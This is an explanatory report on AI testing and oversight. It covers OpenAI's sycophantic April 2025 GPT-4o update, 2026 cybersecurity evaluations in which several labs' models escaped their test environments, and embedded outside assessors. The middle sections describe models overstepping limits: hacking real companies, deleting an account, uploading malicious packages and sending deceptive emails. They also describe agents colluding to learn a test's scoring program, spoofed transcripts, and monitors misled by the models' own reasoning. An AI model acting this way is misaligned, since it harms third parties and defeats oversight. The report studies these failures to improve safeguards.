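By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was a quick way to reduce the damage, but OpenAI later noted in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts affect a model's output less than further training does.

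The previous version, released in late March and known as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. In March, he and other leaders had received many strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding.

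GG was therefore a poor baseline for judging HH. Comparing each update only with the last one can let a fault grow gradually. If OpenAI let the share of flattering replies rise by up to four percentage points per update, five updates that each added three points would all pass, but together they would raise the share by 15 points. A team needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with the current version.

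### The promised reforms

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good. This would give the expert testers' objections a formal role they lacked in April.

The company also said it would:

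- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision
- sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it now says that no launch is small.

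In its promise, OpenAI did not say who would decide whether an objection is serious enough, or how many testers would have to share it. Georgetown Law asked who had approved the April update and what score it had needed to pass, but neither answer is in OpenAI's account.

### A missing metric, a bad decision rule or haste

Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, estimates that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to look at, but emphasises that none showed what was wrong. He adds that researchers naturally trust numbers over a gut feeling, and that models often feel odd during development. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's main conclusion was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy, which it had already begun to develop.

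A sycophancy metric alone might not have changed the decision. OpenAI already measured hallucination and deception but didn't usually let the results stop a launch, and it could have treated a sycophancy score the same way. A moderately bad score would then have been one more concern to weigh against users' enthusiasm.

The programmer and writer Willison (2025) argues in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers' vibe checks. The evidence supports this explanation best. Only the experts' job included noticing faults that nobody had thought to measure, so their disagreement with the numbers was a reason to investigate. OpenAI instead treated good results on other qualities as an answer to their concern. In bank regulators' terms, the testers had expertise but too little standing.

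Commercial haste is harder to establish as a cause. Georgetown Law cites a *Financial Times* report from 10 April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, and notes that the company launched two other products that year before publishing their safety reports. This does not show that a deadline forced the decision. OpenAI ran its usual kinds of check on HH, and another month of the same A/B test would probably have produced the same result.

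Commercial pressure could have influenced the update through the choice of metrics. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team, and the version called HH did well on it. Lambert rejects the idea that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose, saying that the people who train models' behaviour at AI companies aren't thinking about user retention. That may be true, but others at OpenAI helped choose among the finished versions. If a company keeps choosing the version that people return to most, it can end up with a flattering product without intending to.

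### What rule would have stopped the launch?

The simplest rule would let any expert objection cancel an update. It would have stopped HH, but also some good updates. For example, if two of 20 updates had a serious fault, and testers objected to both of them and to six of the 18 good ones, the rule would cancel all eight.

| Rule | Faulty updates stopped | Effect on the 18 good updates |
|---|---|---|
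| Good metrics outweigh objections | 0 | None |
| Any objection cancels the update | 2 | 6 cancelled |
| Any objection brings a week's delay and a targeted test | 2, if the test finds the fault | 6 delayed, if the test clears them |

In this example only one objection in four is right. A delay is still worthwhile if

chance that the objection is right × harm of a faulty launch > cost of the delay

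so a faulty launch has to be more than four times as costly as a week's wait, assuming the test works. For a change to the personality of a product with 500 million weekly users, that seems an easy condition to meet. Even if only one objection in 20 were right, the delay would pay for itself when a faulty launch cost more than 20 times as much.

OpenAI's account doesn't report how often its testers object to updates that turn out well, so outsiders can't judge the trade-off in delaying a release whenever testers object. If testers find something odd in every version, a mandatory delay becomes a routine extra week and people will stop taking it seriously. A company can reduce this problem by having testers write down their objections before they see the A/B results, then recording which objections proved right.

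The delay also has to lead to a useful test. "Slightly off" is too vague to base one on, but the team could have based one on the Slack channel about sycophancy. They could have given the same 200 bad plans to HH and the current version, then had people count how often each version praised them. This would have taken days rather than months.

A fixed limit on sycophancy would also have stopped HH if OpenAI had set it strictly enough, but it would not catch the next fault that OpenAI doesn't measure. Volunteers who write comments are more likely to find such a fault, since ordinary users noticed the sycophancy almost immediately. The best rule for a launch like this would combine a limit for known faults with a short, compulsory delay when experts report something the metrics don't cover.

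### Lawsuits over OpenAI's testing

Several lawsuits make allegations about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, but most concern its original launch in May 2024. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* summarises complaints from November 2025, which allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week so it could launch a day before a Google event. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation that testing was squeezed into one week.

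The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the company knew sycophantic validation would endanger vulnerable users and launched GPT-4o anyway (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it extended its sympathies to the family and was reviewing the filing.

The *Madison Askins complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing to release models faster in the months before a shooting on 17 April 2025. The shooting happened a week before the update's rollout, so the case can't show the update's effects, but evidence about OpenAI's testing that spring could still be relevant.

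Eight US states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026), and Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in October 2026. If internal messages come out in these cases, they may show who approved the April update and how much those people knew about the testers' concerns.

### How OpenAI tests behaviour now

OpenAI published sycophancy results when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke a sycophantic reply, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). Unlike the April test, early A/B tests on real conversations measured sycophancy directly. They found that sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

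OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. If the same grader produced the published results, they may overstate the improvement, because the model could have learned what that particular grader rewards. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with the GPT-4o then in use, not with HH.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health, after OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how well OpenAI's models follow the whole Model Spec, including its guidance on personality and tone. GPT-4o complied on 72% of 596 prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, but GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader and may have favoured its own replies. The prompts cover 225 points of the Spec, an average of fewer than three each, so the test can detect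 a broad decline more easily than a change in one trait.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation, the method most relevant to the April failure. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Graders then count unwanted behaviour in the new replies. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or about 7, and the largest errors were roughly tenfold.

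If OpenAI had replayed March's conversations through HH and counted flattering replies, it would probably have found the sycophancy without asking anyone whether they liked the model. Users noticed the sycophancy within a day, so it was surely far more common than one message in 200,000, the rate below which the method becomes unreliable. But OpenAI would still have had to include flattery among the behaviours it looked for. The method also replaces only one reply at a time, so it could miss harm that builds up as a user and a model respond to each other.

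OpenAI uses simulated users to test its models in long conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in deliberately difficult simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

Even with better measurement, a company still has to decide what to do when users prefer a riskier model. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. According to Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

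OpenAI has since required models to pass some behaviour tests before deployment. Astra had to pass alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, before employees could widely use it as a coding agent. This rule is stricter than the one in force in April 2025, but it applies to the use of coding agents inside the company and would not have covered a change in ChatGPT's personality.

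## The 2026 cybersecurity tests that reached real companies' systems

An AI agent that can reach anything outside its test can do real damage. In 2026, agents reached outside their tests several times during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computer systems. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations when they should have been attacking invented ones. It found the three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and disclosed a fourth in September.

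Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, built all four tests. Its clients include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a hidden piece of information, the flag, on another machine. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet.

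### What the models did

The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September.

| Model | Why it went beyond its target | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its computing allowance |
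| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Copied user data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It tried to reach its target through PyPI, a public library of Python software | Uploaded malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
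| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's system | It recognised the company as real and stopped |

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found the real company. Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to register an account with PyPI, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that uploading such software to the real PyPI was "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet around it was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

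### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Anthropic's public models come with classifiers, programs that block requests for help with hacking. The tests ran without them because they would have blocked the instructions before the models' hacking ability could be measured. When Anthropic later ran three of its classifiers on the records of the incidents, each one triggered on the opening instructions, before the model had done anything. The Claude models did keep their safety training, which shapes how a model behaves but is not an external filter. OpenAI (2026) also lowers safeguards in some cybersecurity tests.

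With the classifiers off, the test environment has to contain the model. The tests are unusually likely to strain it, because they reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and testers run them thousands of times. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When that layer failed, almost no other safeguards were in place to contain the model.

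### What neither company checked

Anthropic blames the open connection on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular but does not explain what each company had promised. Its instructions to the models show that it assumed the tests were isolated. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the company had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and had corrected the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. However, one of the routes to the internet had been open since at least January.

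In the Opus 4.7 test, the model's own machine had direct internet access, a mistake the testers would have caught by trying to load a web page from it. The internal research model got out through the machines it had been told to attack, so to find that route the testers would have had to check every machine the model could reach.

Neither company watched the runs closely enough as they happened or read the transcripts (the records of what a model wrote and did) thoroughly afterwards. For most evaluations, Anthropic ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. The July incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 would have had a 96% chance of missing all six.

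Anthropic looked for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed an accident of its own on 21 July. It began its review on 23 July, found the first signs of a problem that day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

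The first review was also incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of them. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found the January incident among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any, and found no other cases as serious. Using Claude to look for its own misconduct is an obvious weakness, though there were too many transcripts for people to read.

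### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular's mistake also affected its clients OpenAI and Meta. One of OpenAI's models broke into a website that shared a name with its fictional target, and a Meta model hacked a real outside service. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that Irregular called these cases and Anthropic's "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected.

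In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it had told the relevant developers in late July. This is consistent with Anthropic's account if Irregular warned its other clients after hearing from Anthropic. Even so, the public did not learn about Google's case until about seven weeks after the reported warning.

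Constantin argues that one badly configured environment is a supplier-management problem, whereas four companies losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can do. This usefully corrects the idea of four separate breakouts, but it doesn't explain why so many models attacked strangers' systems once they were on the internet.

A different kind of accident, at OpenAI, prompted Anthropic's review. OpenAI was testing its models in a closed environment when they exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and OpenAI says they took test solutions from it. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than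 70,000 messages, and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They were apparently trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so testers can't rely on transcripts alone to find out what happened.

### From an operational failure to faults in the models

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model in a test. Anthropic had wrongly told the models there was no internet access, so on this view they "arguably reasonably" took the real systems they attacked for part of the exercise.

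By 31 August the company had added two faults in the models' own conduct. One was motivated reasoning, which it later called biased reasoning, where the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. On 9 September the company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

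Experiments on the transcripts changed Anthropic's view. For Mythos 5, Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the run, without context, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, whereas during the run the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way in its reasoning.

Researchers also replayed the run from shortly before Mythos 5 settled on its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it kept acting outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If a false belief had caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should have reduced it. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the software by its original route,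 and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same.

Opus 4.7 had a different fault. In its reasoning, it openly described the company as real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, and the model kept engaging with the company's website in about two-thirds of replays. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

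The internal research model had been the reassuring case in July, because it stopped once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have taken about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. If its decisions were correlated, as Anthropic thinks possible, it might have continued indefinitely.

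These experiments have limits. The researchers edited the transcripts, used language models to grade most of the results, and often started with the model already well into an attack. Anthropic was also testing its own product, although the September account is less flattering to the company than the July one, and so more credible. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information.

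A separate case supports the revised diagnosis. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing, which was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. According to Martin, the model invented online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to its developers. AISI said that the attempts failed and that it found no resulting harm. Because the internet access was intentional, a configuration error can't be the whole explanation.

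#### A choice between two versions

Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it identified a decision it regrets. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them partly on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found much more usable and which did only slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between training runs. OpenAI made a similar decision in April 2025, when it released an update because people liked it, despite a weak warning about it. In Anthropic's case, the warning came from the tests.

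In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay out of bounds, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both later models. The software that ran the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the models correctly identified the exercise as simulated, so these figures don't predict how often such actions occur in real use. They do suggest that test teams should still plan for a model that goes out of bounds.

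### Five duties for a test team

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It resumed them once it had rules for partners that test such models with reduced safeguards. It says it follows the same rules. The table lists these rules as duties. The last duty is partly an addition, because the rules require a monitor to alert a human but don't specify which one.

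| Duty | What the team does | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Verify isolation before each evaluation | Checks every route out, and has the model itself look for one under close supervision | Models used routes that nobody had checked |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | Makes sure a solution exists and the target stays available | One target shut down mid-test, and a model disabled another |
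| State the scope as an instruction | Lists permitted targets and actions, and writes "you should not access the internet" instead of "you do not have internet access" | The instructions were false, and set no limit on where to look for the flag |
| Monitor live | Watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that leaves the scope | Attacks continued for hours |
| Name who can stop a run | Puts a particular person on call, and gives the model a working way to give up | Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times and couldn't |

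The broken command that trapped Opus 4.6 was in Anthropic's software, not Irregular's. A working command might have prevented a good deal of harm. When researchers replayed the internal model's run and let it abandon a broken task, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

None of these duties is enough alone. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The original run had almost 1,900 actions, so one sentence at the start would probably have lost its effect long before the end, which is why the network also has to enforce the limit.

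Monitors can fail too. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it classified the activity as allowed based on the model's statements about a simulation. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A team should therefore have a monitor judge the actions separately from the model's explanation of them, and keep network logs that the model can't alter.

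Isolating a model from the internet makes a test less realistic, since the model may do worse than a real attacker who has access. When a test needs internet access, Anthropic now works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. If they can't, the sensible choice is to keep the model isolated and accept a less realistic test.

#### Dividing the work with a vendor

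The vendor that builds an environment is best placed to seal it. The developer knows which safeguards it has removed and how capable the new model is, so it should check the seal independently before the first run. Their contract should name one owner for each duty and one person on each side who can end a run at any hour. It should also set a deadline for reporting incidents, including faults the vendor discovers through another client. The vendor can describe these faults without identifying that client.

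Anthropic now approaches the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". If both companies did the same, they would duplicate some checks, but that would be a minor problem compared with breaking into a third party's database.

### Testing an agent that handles email, payments or data

Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and its released models have safeguards that these tests lacked. But models have also tried to cross boundaries in work other than hacking. In simulated software and data-engineering tasks that a model couldn't finish without probing or crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it about 60% of the time, Opus 5 about 15%, and Mythos 5.1 never. During training, Mythos 5 once bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card without clear permission, reasoning that it was in a sandbox (a closed test environment). That was correct, but if the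 test had been connected to a real card, the same reasoning would have led the model to spend someone's money.

Suppose a company is testing an agent that reads suppliers' emails, looks up their invoices in a database and pays them. The test should use a copy of the database, a practice version of the payment system and invented suppliers, as Google's red team uses artificial accounts. The agent's passwords should work only in these test systems. Before each round, an engineer uses those passwords to try to email an outside address, make a real one-cent payment and open the live database. If any of these attempts succeeds, the test doesn't start.

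The team should also check that no invented supplier shares a name with a real one. Some test invoices should be impossible to pay, perhaps because the supplier is missing from the records, but the team has to plan these and tell the agent how to handle them. The team could write, "Pay only suppliers on this list. If you can't complete a payment, stop and report it." Without that instruction, an agent might pay a company with a similar name, much as Opus 4.7 attacked one.

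When the company moves on to real invoices, it should also set limits outside the model. If the bank caps the agent at $50 per payment and 20 payments a day, the agent can wrongly pay out at most $1,000 a day. Email needs a different limit, such as having an employee approve each message to a new address, because one message can do a lot of harm.

Simmons (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* that security specialists drew a similar lesson from the July incidents. They urged organisations to strengthen operational controls and identity management, which determines the accounts and systems each person or program may use. A small company can start by giving the agent its own account instead of an employee's. The agent then can't reach the employee's other systems, and whoever is on call can switch it off without locking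 the employee out.

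## Outside assessors and internal audit

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work in their offices and examine how the companies test and control their models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed this in September. He wanted every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised much the same for OpenAI.

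OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, usually to measure particular abilities before a launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes what such tests miss. A model can do harm long before its release, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't see if they receive only the finished model. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, wanted an inside role itself, but its argument is sound.

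### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the Hugging Face attack. Six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

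A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with an agreed scope. They are Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and its safety practices | Internal tools and systems, with broad access | Its own reports; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
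| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Its own report, with redactions of confidential information |
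| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected evaluations | Its own report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Lessons as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Six Apollo Research staff will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

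Critics complain most about the limits on talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

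The GPT-4o update shows why access to staff messages matters. An assessor could have read every test result and found nothing about sycophancy, because the staff worried about it were discussing it in a Slack channel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. His conclusion seems right, judging by the published terms.

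Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to address findings before assessors publish them. Security researchers often agree to such delays because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. This reason is much weaker when the finding is that a company described its own risks badly.

#### Who pays

METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies or their employees, although the companies give it free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

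Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, it is closer to a specialist supplier than to an outside check.

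### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The work began two months before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, so it is only partly a test of the new terms.

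Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or three times the old one. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's combined benchmark index, on which the company's scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

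That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR thought most of these analyses fitted about equally well. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, with hiring and other changes behind the rest.

Inside access seems to have changed the assessors' minds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of METR's technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The scores of models that Anthropic hadn't released made the faster trend much easier to see, and nobody outside the company could have used those scores.

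#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August Anthropic published a risk report setting out its argument about how much danger its models pose. In the public version, it wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

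METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It judged that the public wording understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined 1.3.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests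 that METR's work added pressure, but the filing doesn't show that this work changed the decision.

#### What the public can't check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR lists key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things it saw but couldn't describe. Readers can examine the benchmark analysis but have to trust METR about much of what convinced it. METR thought they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

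The company's stated reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to check. The reason is plausible, since rivals could use information about how Anthropic speeds up its research. But it would also justify removing almost any good evidence on this subject, so redactions that are narrow in principle can still remove the most important evidence in a report.

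METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material. The companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which non-public information could appear in it.

Two smaller exercises led more directly to fixes. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low but found that the report did not give enough evidence to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to correct the public version. Later in the year, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities.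 OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified the patches.

### The three lines model

An internal auditor could read everything that METR had to leave out, and would remain at the company after the outside assessors had finished. Large companies often organise risk management by the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line consists of the people who build and run a product and manage its risks day to day. The second line sets the rules for managing risk, advises on them and challenges the builders. Internal auditors are the third line. They check whether the other two are doing their jobs, and report to the board of directors as well as to the managers they audit.

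At an AI developer, the engineers who run a cybersecurity test belong to the first line. A central safety or security team in the second line would require them to prove that the test is isolated from the internet and check that they had done so. An internal auditor would ask for that proof for a sample of past tests. This audit could have found the open connections behind the 2026 incidents before a model used one.

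*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for a third line, internal audit, at companies that build the most advanced models. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and it is hard to prevent harm once a model is in use. Yet the developers did not seem to follow established practice in managing risk. Schuett thinks internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate view of the risks than senior managers would, and offer whistleblowers someone to approach.

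Schuett's case rests largely on the experience of other industries, and JPMorgan's losses show that a bank can have all three lines and still fail. Auditors also need to understand AI research well enough to recognize an evasive answer, and people who do are expensive and usually prefer to build models. Schuett presents internal audit as an obvious first step that might not be sufficient. Internal audit helps only if the board wants to hear bad news and acts on it.

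### An internal audit, stage by stage

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a five-stage procedure that internal auditors could follow before a launch. Each stage produces documents that others can inspect later. Auditors at a bank could, for example, apply it to a customer chatbot.

The auditors begin with scoping, when they read about the chatbot's purpose and the principles the bank has promised to follow, and consider whom the chatbot could harm. They hardly use the chatbot itself at this stage. They might decide to concentrate on customers in financial distress, because the bank has promised to treat them with particular care.

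In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built each part and interview them about how they made the important decisions. They may learn that a product manager defined a "resolved" case without asking the complaints staff. The auditors also start a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing how each part could fail and what would follow. For example, if the chatbot misses a sign of distress, the customer may get a standard reply about late fees instead of a call from a specialist.

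The auditors next collect artifacts, working through a checklist of the documents that should exist, such as descriptions of the training data and the model, test results and approvals. Missing documents are informative too. If nobody can produce the reasoning behind the 95% criterion for sorting cases, the criterion may have been chosen without any.

The auditors do most of their testing only after this. They try the chatbot themselves, including with hostile inputs, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity. A missed sign of distress in one conversation in 200 would probably rank above a clumsy greeting in one in 10.

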